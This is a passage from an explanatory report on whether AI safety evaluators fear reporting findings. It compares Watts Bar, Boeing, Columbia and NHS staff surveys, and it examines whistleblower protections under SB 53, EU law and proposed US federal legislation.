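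The Royal Commission found no evidence that Scott Morrison, the minister who approved the scheme's development, had asked officials to avoid new legislation. He denied it under oath, and every official who gave evidence on the point agreed. Yet the commission was struck by how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". These findings are compatible because officials who know that a minister wants savings can guess which advice will please him, even if he threatens no one.

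Andrew Podger, a former head of the public service commission, thinks insecure jobs at the top are part of the problem. According to Riotact, he argues that department heads need some assurance that they will not lose their posts for giving frank advice. That assurance would help a department head more than a junior lawyer, whose career depends on the people just above her. A secure department head could also ignore that lawyer without much risk.

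The unfinished 2018 advice shows a simpler way to avoid an unwelcome finding, which is to leave it in draft. A final opinion that the scheme was unlawful would have been hard to ignore, but officials could treat a draft as incomplete. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that within three months of receiving a draft, officials either have it finalised or record why they decided not to. By February 2026 the government had implemented most of the recommendations on legal advice. The same rule could apply to a draft evaluation of an AI model. Managers could still reject a finding, but one of them would have to record a reason.

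### The Veterans Affairs employee

In October 2020 a technologist joined the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) on a government fellowship to help speed up decisions on disability benefits. The department was using an AI tool that it expected to cut three to five days from each decision. He tested the tool and found it gave wrong predictions. His analysis of 716,000 claims indicated that the tool slowed decisions by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated claims.

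Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, reports that the whistleblower warned his supervisor in March 2021 and published a blog post in April with the VA's approval. The department deployed a new version with the same underlying model, and in May he took the matter to the chief technology officer. In July the VA withdrew the tool because it probably did not reduce waiting times. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the whistleblower's contract. The whistleblower lost his job on 7 July, when his performance rating was "Fully Successful".

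On 22 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals was wrong to refuse Santiago's case. The judges found his allegations of gross mismanagement detailed enough for the case to proceed, but did not decide whether the VA had retaliated. One judge agreed with the result but cautioned that the ruling should not discourage experiments to reduce the backlog of claims. Santiago reports no explanation from the VA for letting him go, and a fellowship can end for many reasons.

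His good rating makes poor performance a less likely reason, and the withdrawal of the tool supports his main finding. But he waited more than five years to learn that the board had to hear his case. A colleague deciding whether to publish similar data would have to weigh that delay against publishing, even if she was sure of winning. The VA's approval of his blog post shows that permission to publish does not guarantee how the employee will be treated afterwards.

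### Government AI evaluators

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test advanced AI models for their governments. There appears to be no direct public evidence that staff at either body have withheld or softened findings out of fear. But neither body appears to have published a survey like the NRC's, so the lack of evidence does not show that staff feel free to speak.

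Government examiners face some of the same pressures as other officials. The American and British bodies both began by testing models under voluntary agreements, so a developer unhappy with a harsh report could offer less access next time, as METR feared when it investigated OpenAI. Both have also hired from the industry. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American body, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist at the British one. People with that experience know where to look for faults, but they may also share some of the companies' assumptions or want to return to the industry.

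Political direction is easier to see. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from these bodies' names and put more emphasis on security and, in the American case, innovation. An elected government is entitled to change what its evaluators work on, and an evaluator who stops studying bias because her agency no longer covers it is not censoring herself. She would be censoring herself if she found a serious fault within her remit and did not report it because she thought ministers would see it as an obstacle to growth.

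The two governments could look for this when both bodies test the same model. If the two teams' private ratings agreed but one body's published reports were consistently milder, an auditor could ask who had changed them and why. Secrecy rules might explain some missing details, but not why a fault both teams privately rated as serious was published as minor.

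## What nuclear power, aviation and medicine have measured

For decades, nuclear and aviation regulators have used interviews, complaints and surveys to look for fear of speaking up among people with safety duties. England's health service asks its staff about this fear every year. Investigators in these industries also study accidents in detail, which gives some evidence of the harm that resulted when people stayed silent.

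### The safety conscious work environment

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator whose own staff have reported fear of reprisal, expects the companies it licenses to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", where employees can raise safety concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation. The NRC's *Safety Conscious Work Environment* also addresses the belief that raising concerns is futile, by saying that managers should review concerns promptly, rank them by their importance to safety and tell the person who raised them what happened.

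The commission set out this policy in *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996). Under later NRC guidance, companies are "expected, although not required by regulation" to follow it. But retaliating against a worker for raising a safety concern is illegal, and the NRC (1996) has the authority to investigate.

To prove retaliation, investigators have to show why a manager punished a particular person, which is often as hard to settle as the reasons for OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026. But they can find that a workplace is chilled by showing only that people there are afraid to speak. When the NRC finds widespread fear, it can send the company a public letter describing the problem and asking for a plan to fix it.

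### The Watts Bar letter

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the US government, runs the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee. In late 2015 the NRC began to review whether the plant's operators felt able to raise concerns, after inspections and complaints suggested they did not. In January 2016 TVA's own inspector general received a complaint about a "chilled/hostile" environment among the operators and passed information to the NRC, according to *NTD Consulting Group, LLC's Assessment of Tennessee Valley Authority's Evaluation* (2017).

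On 23 March 2016 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) a letter titled *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns*. The NRC had concluded that operators feared retaliation and did not feel that managers were dealing with their concerns. People outside the control room had also unduly influenced licensed operators, which affected how they ran the plant. TVA's own reporting programmes had given managers chances to notice some of this, but the managers had not fully acknowledged or acted on the information.

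The NRC acted at Watts Bar because staff were afraid to raise concerns, before that fear had contributed to an accident. It had found no serious safety violations or significant safety problems with the plant itself. TVA was already under an NRC order over similar earlier problems at its three nuclear stations, so promises to improve had not been enough.

The NRC gave TVA 30 days to provide a plan. It asked how people independent of the operations department would assess the problem, whether other departments had it too, and how TVA would measure whether its remedies worked. It also told TVA to inform the workforce about the letter promptly. Employees who had thought only they were afraid could then learn that colleagues had reported the same fear to the regulator.

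TVA agreed that the operations department had a problem. Electricity Forum's *TVA will outline changes made to limit chilling environment* reports that a TVA vice-president acknowledged some workers may have felt intimidated, or thought managers were putting production first, as TVA prepared to start the plant's second reactor. NRC inspectors followed up that September (NRC, 2016). By April 2017 they had judged that the plant's audits and its use of lessons from elsewhere adequately supported nuclear safety. They also interviewed staff as part of evaluating the programmes meant to keep them willing to speak up (NRC, 2017).

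The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* quotes the inspector general's finding that TVA management had "inappropriately influenced" two of TVA's reviews of itself, one of them supposedly independent. TVA's Employee Concerns Program, which takes complaints from staff, had told the independent investigators what they could include and had written their executive summary. The inspector general also heard of harassment and retaliation in other departments.

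After mediation in June 2017, TVA accepted a binding order requiring a long list of corrective actions. It was still reporting its progress to the NRC in October 2018, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held Re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*. That was more than two and a half years after the letter, even though the NRC could inspect the plant at will. Watts Bar is good evidence that outsiders can detect fear, but it provides little evidence about the harm fear causes, because no accident followed.

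### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its work to employees of the companies it regulates. At Boeing, a unit of more than 1,000 people approves designs, witnesses tests and inspects aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The FAA expert panel's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* explains that unit members are legally distinct from Boeing while doing this work and must act independently of it. But they are still Boeing employees, so they may have to reject a design by the company that pays them.

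In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its unit members about undue pressure, and more than 520 took part. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), 39 per cent believed they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had perceived it more than once. DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee, wrote in a letter that 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

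The 29 per cent is the better measure of a chilling effect, because people can feel pressure and still report it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97 per cent of those surveyed understood the reporting process. If the same people answered both questions, at least 26 per cent knew how to report undue pressure but still worried about what would happen if they did.

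Boeing's presentation of the survey, which the House Transportation Committee (2019) printed in its hearing record, gives examples of undue pressure. Managers might shop around for a unit member who would agree with them, threaten someone through pay decisions, or allow too little time for the work. Boeing planned to define undue pressure more clearly, improve its training and let anyone submit a concern. The company therefore knew about the problem and was working on it two years before the first 737 MAX crash.

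The two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee (2020) documented several cases in which Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA failed to alert it to potential safety or certification problems. This finding and the survey together don't show that fear led to the crashes. The survey covered people working on several airliners, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*. Respondents also mentioned heavy workloads and confusion about their dual role, and some who said nothing to the FAA may have thought the design was safe.

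Speaking up didn't always help either. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, urged its general manager to pause production over safety concerns. Pierson says that when he pointed out that the military would stop in such conditions, the general manager replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". He retired early that August. After the first crash he wrote to Muilenburg and then to the board, which never answered.

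Muilenburg later testified that Boeing had examined Pierson's concerns and added quality checks. The committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described had contributed to either crash. His case is therefore better evidence that warnings were futile at Boeing than that heeding him would have saved the passengers.

### What changed at Boeing after the crashes

Boeing created a reporting portal, Speak Up, in 2019, and later moved the management of its FAA unit away from the engineers whose designs the unit checks. An expert panel set up under a 2020 law then spent a year examining the results. It held more than 250 interviews, analysed seven surveys and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. In its February 2024 report, the panel said Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that several remained.

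| What the panel found at Boeing | Why it could discourage people |
|---|---|
| Managers who decided pay and discipline might also investigate safety reports from their own staff | Some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation |
| Employees distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up | A report might be traced to the person who made it |
| Company supervisors helped to audit engineers' work for the FAA | The same supervisors influenced those engineers' pay and careers |
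| Managers still ranked unit members for salaries and furloughs | They could punish someone without dismissing her |

Some unit members said their leaders had treated them differently, or given them new assignments they had not asked for, after concerns about interference arose. One respondent to AIWI's survey of AI company staff feared similar "subtle, indirect consequences".

The panel also found that Boeing employees reported most concerns to their managers, who did not consistently enter them in the company's safety system. Boeing may have received many more warnings than its records contained. The interviews may also have missed some of the employees' fear, because several interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed employees beforehand. A briefing can be harmless, but a nervous employee may take it as a hint to be careful.

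The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). A month later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general (2024) found that the FAA had not made Boeing give enough detail about alleged undue pressure, and that changes to the FAA's review process had delayed its handling of complaints. The FAA also had not decided what Boeing must achieve to regain the powers it had lost. According to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA agreed to set measurable criteria by 30 September 2025.

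In May 2025 the FAA gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its authority to do delegated work. AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025) reports that one criterion was that Boeing had introduced policies against interference with unit members. It is easier to check whether such policies exist than whether unit members are still afraid. A draft FAA policy described by AirInsight would also require companies to survey their unit members anonymously about interference every year.

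Broderick's *Survey Flags Concerns Within Boeing's FAA Designees* describes a later, independent survey of Boeing's unit members, which the company backed. Many felt less pressure than before, but nearly 25 per cent still feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns. The 2016 figure was 29 per cent, but the two surveys may have asked different questions, so the difference may not show an improvement. Even if the 520 respondents in 2016 had been a random sample, the true share of the unit could have been anywhere from about 25 to 33 per cent.

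Boeing's wider workforce seems more content. In *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026), the company says employees answered every original question in its culture survey more positively in November 2025 than they had nine months earlier. Boeing is reporting on its own survey, though, and people who only build aircraft face less conflict between Boeing's interests and the FAA's than people who also approve aircraft for the FAA.

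The FAA barred Boeing from issuing final safety certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, it had Boeing and its own inspectors issue them in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the FAA (2026) saw comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and it returned the whole task to Boeing in July 2026. If Boeing's staff had been overlooking faults that FAA inspectors caught, the comparison should have had a good chance of showing it. But it covered only the last stage of production, so an engineer's fear of questioning a new design would not have affected the result.

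### The email about Columbia

On 16 January 2003, insulating foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Columbia and struck its left wing. When the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot gas entered through the damage and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers had worried about the strike during the flight and had asked three times for images of the wing. The images could have shown the damage, but NASA managers did not pursue the requests.

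Rodney Rocha, one of these engineers, drafted an email calling the decision not to seek images "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, although nobody had threatened him. He told the board that he did not want to jump the chain of command and that, having already raised the matter, he would defer to his managers. The belief that an employee should not go over the boss's head is one of those Detert and Edmondson measured.

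The board also found that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof. Engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. The engineers needed images to prove the damage but could not get them without proof. An AI evaluator is in much the same position if her manager wants firm evidence of a dangerous capability before approving the tests that would provide it.

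Managers might have ignored Rocha's email if he had sent it, since they had already turned down the engineers' requests. But if they had learned of the damage early in the flight, they could have attempted a rescue with another shuttle, which the board considered risky but feasible. Hindsight also makes Rocha's fears look more justified than they did at the time, because foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster. Investigators found his draft because Columbia was lost. Engineers may have written similar drafts on safe flights, but nobody would have looked for them.

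### Why better hospital teams reported more errors

Amy Edmondson, a researcher who studies teams, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight units in two hospitals. Staff answered questions about their leaders and teamwork, while medical researchers spent six months looking for drug errors in staff reports and patients' charts. The highest rate of detected errors was about ten times the lowest, and units with better leadership had higher rates.

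Edmondson suspected that good leaders made people more willing to admit mistakes. To check, she had a research assistant observe each unit and interview its staff without knowing its error rate or survey scores. The assistant's ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors. In the more open units, staff treated mistakes as normal and worth discussing, while in others they expected blame.

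This is the main reason to treat a rise in reports as possibly good news, though the study covered only eight units. The open units might also have made more errors, for example because their patients were sicker and needed more drugs. The assistant's ranking supports Edmondson's explanation, but it can't show how many errors the other units hid.

When reports of drug errors rise, a hospital can better judge whether staff are making more errors or reporting more of them if it also counts harm that staff cannot hide. Suppose reports on a ward rise from 20 to 60 in a year. If the number of patients seriously harmed by drugs stays at four, staff have probably become more willing to report. If it rises to 12, they are probably making more errors. Chance could easily skew numbers this small, so the comparison works better across a whole hospital than on one ward.

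The National Health Service (NHS) in England asks its staff directly whether they feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns them. In its 2024 staff survey, which drew more than 700,000 responses, about 62 per cent agreed that they did, down from about 66 per cent in 2020. The remaining 38 per cent include people who neither agreed nor disagreed, so not all of them were afraid.

Only about half of respondents were confident that their organisation would address a concern. At least one in eight therefore felt safe speaking up but were not confident that their organisation would act. The answers also depended on the subject. Just over 70 per cent said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice. Clinical staff have a recognised duty to protect patients, which may make these concerns easier to raise than complaints about how managers behave.

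### What carries over to AI

AI companies could copy the surveys almost unchanged. Every year they could ask safety staff whether they had felt pressure to change a finding or feared the consequences of reporting it, and publish the answers to each question. Watts Bar shows the danger of letting the company decide what the investigators may write. Boeing can survey hundreds of unit members without exposing anyone, but if two people on a safety team of eight say they are afraid, their manager may guess who they are. An outside body could combine the answers from several companies before publishing them.

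Outside evaluators could also adapt the FAA's alternate weeks by repeating a developer's safety tests on a random selection of its models and rating the results without seeing the developer's ratings. If the developer's staff consistently rated the same results as less serious, someone could ask whether fear, habit or honest disagreement explained the difference. The comparison would be fair only if the developer gave outsiders the same access as its own staff.

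Other parts of these systems depend on formal authority that AI evaluators usually lack. Senior operators at Watts Bar hold licences that make them responsible for directing the reactor's operation, so the NRC could object to outsiders directing the operators. Boeing's unit members have similar standing when they act for the FAA. An evaluator at an AI company usually has neither a licence nor delegated power. If a vice-president overrules her, that is ordinary management, and no rule defines when it becomes interference.

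Aviation and nuclear regulators also control approvals that companies need to do business. Boeing needs certificates to deliver aircraft, and it waited years to regain the power to issue them itself. American AI developers generally need no comparable licence to train a model, so the effect of a letter like the one to Watts Bar would depend more on embarrassment. It might still have some effect on a company that had just gone public or was about to.

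People in a nuclear plant largely agree on what they are trying to prevent. They may argue about whether a valve is faulty, but not about whether a reactor can melt down. Staff at an AI company may disagree about whether a strange test result is a sign of danger or a flaw in the test, so when someone stops raising a concern, it is harder to tell whether they are censoring themselves or have changed their mind. Many of these staff also warn of harms that have not happened and that no law yet forbids. The NRC's approach covers safety concerns in general, so it is more useful here than a law that protects only reports of violations. An AI regulator that copied it would still have to decide which worries counted as safety concerns.

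The accident record is the hardest thing to replace. AI has had incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and investigators can look for warnings that came before them. But there is no such record for the worst harms that safety staff fear. Suppose that fear among staff doubles a company's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 to 2 per cent. A company with staff who speak openly would then have a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and a company with frightened staff would have an 82 per cent chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no help in telling the two companies apart.

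## Legal protection and rewards for people who report

In most of the United States, people who report a danger at work have legal protection only if their employer has broken a law, and many of the dangers that worry safety staff at AI companies don't involve breaking one. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose own tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and misrepresents the test results in public. It is highly uncertain whether this would be illegal, so an employee who confidentially gave the results to a government agency might have no legal recourse if the company fired her.

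Federal protection for private-sector workers depends largely on the industry. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) points out that aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining all have their own whistleblower laws, but AI does not. Forty-four states restrict dismissals over disclosures in the public interest, but courts there have wanted the employee to name a specific statute that the employer broke. Some existing laws do protect people who report dangers that break no law. Federal employees are protected if the danger is "substantial and specific", and railway workers are protected when they report hazardous conditions.

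### Rules in California, the EU and Illinois

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has partly closed this gap since January 2026. The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains a clause much like California's, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Until then, AI staff in Illinois depend on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

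| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or certain colleagues who can investigate | Legal fees; court orders, including temporary ones while the case continues |
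| EU: Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers | A breach of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office; the public in some cases | Set by national law; the employer has to justify the penalty |
| Illinois: AI clause (from January 2027) | The same group as in California | The same dangers; a breach of the Illinois act | A state emergency agency and much the same recipients as in California | None in the clause, and the act creates no right to sue |
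| Illinois: general Whistleblower Act | Employees in any industry | A breach of law; a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Government agencies, superiors | A lawsuit |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition, which FindLaw reproduces, covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

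The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that this threshold could itself have a chilling effect, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new AI risk exactly. An evaluator who expects between 20 and 100 casualties can't be sure she is protected. But she does not have to be right about the danger, because the law requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that it exists.

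SB 53 also helps employees outside the safety team. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from misleading the public about catastrophic risks. Because these are now legal duties, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach to the authorities.

Large developers must also give the covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to directors every quarter. The updates could help people who stay silent because they expect nothing to happen. But an employee can use the channel with only a good-faith concern, and she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. If she reports a vague worry and the company identifies her and retaliates, she may have no legal claim. The Institute for Law & AI notes that companies are not explicitly barred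 from trying to identify her.

Europe has a similar mismatch. People with a professional connection to an AI developer can report anonymously to the AI Office, answer its questions and follow the case through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. AIWI says the tool also accepts reports of activities that could endanger health or fundamental rights. But the legal protection covers only people who report breaches of the AI Act and whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool but would probably have to rely on American law if she lost her job.

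### The last-minute changes to SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, lawmakers narrowed this to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A California Legislature analysis lists the "removal of contractors" among the changes. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* reports that lawmakers also cut protection for outside evaluation organisations, which non-disclosure agreements can still prevent from speaking out.

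Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said soon after it passed that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to say who had taken part. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said the reason was that more people might use the protection unfairly if too many had it, and that AI companies worried about trade secrets and public disputes. This is a reasonable argument for limiting where people may send information, but a weaker one for excluding contractors, who may see the same secrets as employees and could have been held to the same short list of recipients.

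SB 53, as printed by FindLaw, protects people who report before harm occurs if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. The San Francisco Public Press goes too far when, in a comparison with other laws, it lists SB 53 as giving them no protection. Most of the "critical safety incidents" listed in the law involve actual harm, but that list determines which employees have protection, not what they may report.

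It is still unclear who belongs to that group. It could be read broadly to include everyone who works on information security, or narrowly to include only part of the safety team. An engineer who is unsure whether she belongs may keep quiet.

### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* lists three things they could report: violations of federal law involving AI, a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, and security failures that could let others acquire AI technology. The bill would cover reports to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a superior, but not to the press. Someone who proved retaliation could get their job back, double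 back pay and compensation. No contract could waive these rights.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want changes, especially to the phrase "appropriately respond". Under this wording, an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could point to almost any response, such as a meeting or a new filter, to argue that she was not protected. The phrase has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law, so early cases would be unpredictable.

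In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of becoming law. Congress appears not to have enacted either version by early December, and either version will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

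The FRONTIER Act, which members of the House introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had protected whistleblowers across the industry. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the FRONTIER Act, found that the sponsors had dropped those protections, even though the bill's confidential reporting channel would be open to the public, including employees. The analysis concludes that employees who used the channel would lose their jobs. That is too pessimistic for California, where the general whistleblower law already protects people who report federal violations, but it may be right about reports of dangers that break no law.

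Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September and to add language on containing AI systems. A Senate bill from October would have the Pentagon set reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes duties for companies rather than rights for their staff. It is less clear whether two other proposals from late 2026, SAFE AI and MONITOR, would protect people who report.

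### A contractor who finds a lawful hazard

Suppose a self-employed red-teamer is testing a model for a large developer. She finds that a criminal could use it to shut down hospital computers across a region, which might kill hundreds of patients. The developer plans to release the model with weak safeguards, and no American law forbids this. She expects to lose her contract if she tells a government agency.

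In California she would have almost no protection, because both SB 53 and the general whistleblower law cover only employees. A contractor who worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that she was really an employee, but three months is probably too short. Even an employee on the safety team could have difficulty, because a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a criminal is giving the orders. The employee would have a stronger case if the company's safety framework ruled out releasing a model with this ability, because she could then report the release as a breach of SB 53.

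An employee in Illinois could report the hazard under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which sets no minimum number of deaths, but an independent contractor probably could not. New York's general law would suit the red-teamer better. The Institute for Law & AI explains that it covers contractors and applies to dangers even when no law has been broken.

EU law would protect her as a contractor if it governed her contract and she had reasonable grounds to think the developer had breached the AI Act. She might well have such grounds, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Releasing this model with weak safeguards could therefore breach the Act, even if it is lawful in California.

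The EU's code of practice for these developers goes further. Companies that sign it commit not to retaliate against "any person" who gives authorities well-founded information about systemic risks that they learned through work for the company (quoted in Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). This would cover a contractor and would apply even if no law had been broken. But because the commitment is in a code, she might not be able to enforce it in court herself.

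The proposed federal act would also cover her if she could show that the developer had failed to respond appropriately. It would not protect her if she worked for an outside evaluation organisation that the developer had invited to test the model. Gitau and colleagues point out that the developer would then be neither her employer nor her client, so she would have no claim against it. They propose protecting anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

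### Proving that a dismissal was retaliation

An employee covered by one of these laws still has to connect her report to her dismissal. Under SB 53, she must first show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

Suppose a judge sees a 70 per cent chance that an employee's report contributed to her dismissal, and a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. The employee would lose if she had to prove that she would have kept her job without the report. Under SB 53 she wins, because the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her regardless, and a 60 per cent chance doesn't meet that standard.

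This rule has not always been enough. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, uses the same two steps. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly found that employees won 3.6 per cent of cases at the initial stage and 6.5 per cent of appeals in the Act's first three years. These figures exclude settlements, and some of the claims were no doubt weak. But officials also rejected many claims without considering why the employees had lost their jobs. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. AI evaluators employed by outside organisations could also lose because of who employs them.

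A California law, SB 497, has since made one part of the proof easier. Courts there now presume that a penalty within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule in the federal act. The rule could be too powerful for safety staff, because they raise concerns as part of their job, so almost any dismissal might fall within 90 days of a protected report.

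Even strong rules of proof would not settle the dispute over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals. Tomek Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, so his messages to METR would not be protected, although warnings to his own managers might be.

### Evidence on rewards

Employees do expose serious wrongdoing, but their careers often suffer for it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of them, a larger share than auditors or the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Of the employees whose names were known, 82 per cent said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change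 significantly.

The same study contains some of the best evidence for rewards. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, which matters most in healthcare because the government pays for so much of it. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. A gap this large is hard to explain without the rewards, although healthcare differs in other ways too. For example, false bills leave a paper trail that many employees can see.

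The SEC has run its own reward programme since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in cases where they exceed $1 million. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. That averages about $5 million each, though a few very large awards raise the figure.

In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether the programme also prevents fraud by comparing companies already exposed to state reward laws with companies that were not. They estimated that the programme cut accounting fraud in the second group by 12 to 22 per cent relative to the first. Dodd-Frank introduced rewards and new protections together, so the result does not show which mattered more.

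The SEC's reward scheme would be hard to copy for AI safety. The SEC pays rewards out of penalties, and a company that creates a lawful hazard pays no penalty. Even when a company breaches SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30 per cent share would be at most $300,000, which is little compensation for an evaluator who could lose $2 million in equity. A government could instead reward useful warnings from a fixed fund, but someone would then have to decide how much to pay for a warning about a disaster that never happened.

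### Objections to whistleblower laws

Companies fear that whistleblowers will reveal trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues reply that a test result showing a danger may not be a trade secret, and that whistleblowers can send sensitive evidence to the authorities without giving it to competitors. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already protects confidential disclosures to officials or a lawyer, but only when they are made to report a suspected violation of law, so a red-teamer who reports a hazard that breaks no law might not be protected. Agencies can also leak information or be hacked, which is a good reason to give them secure channels and only the information they need.

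Employees might also report in bad faith to protect their jobs. *More on SB 53* describes the law as a possible "layoff shield". An employee who expected to lose her job could file a claim and get a court order freezing the decision for months. She would need to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law, and the company could not suspend the order by appealing. SB 53 does let the company discipline or dismiss her for unrelated conduct. That exception covers an employee who steals or harasses a colleague, but it less clearly covers one whose job the company is cutting to save money.

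The low standard lets a court act before it has full proof. If the court waited, the employee would be out of her job for years and her colleagues would conclude that reporting is risky. Judges must consider this "chilling effect on other covered employees" when deciding whether a temporary order is fair. A judge could reduce the harm from mistakes by hearing disputed cases quickly.

Rewards might also tempt people to go straight to a regulator instead of letting their employer fix the problem. To limit this, the SEC treats an employee who reports internally first as having reported to the agency on the same date, provided she contacts it within 120 days. The SEC has said in several annual reports that roughly three-quarters or more of the insiders it rewarded had raised their concerns internally. This suggests that many people turn to a regulator only after their employer has disappointed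 them, though the figure does not cover tipsters who received no reward.

The law can also push employees to report outside their company. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her manager has to rely on other laws. SB 53 and the proposed federal act also protect internal reports, so staff would not have to bypass their managers to be protected.

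### Why people may still be afraid

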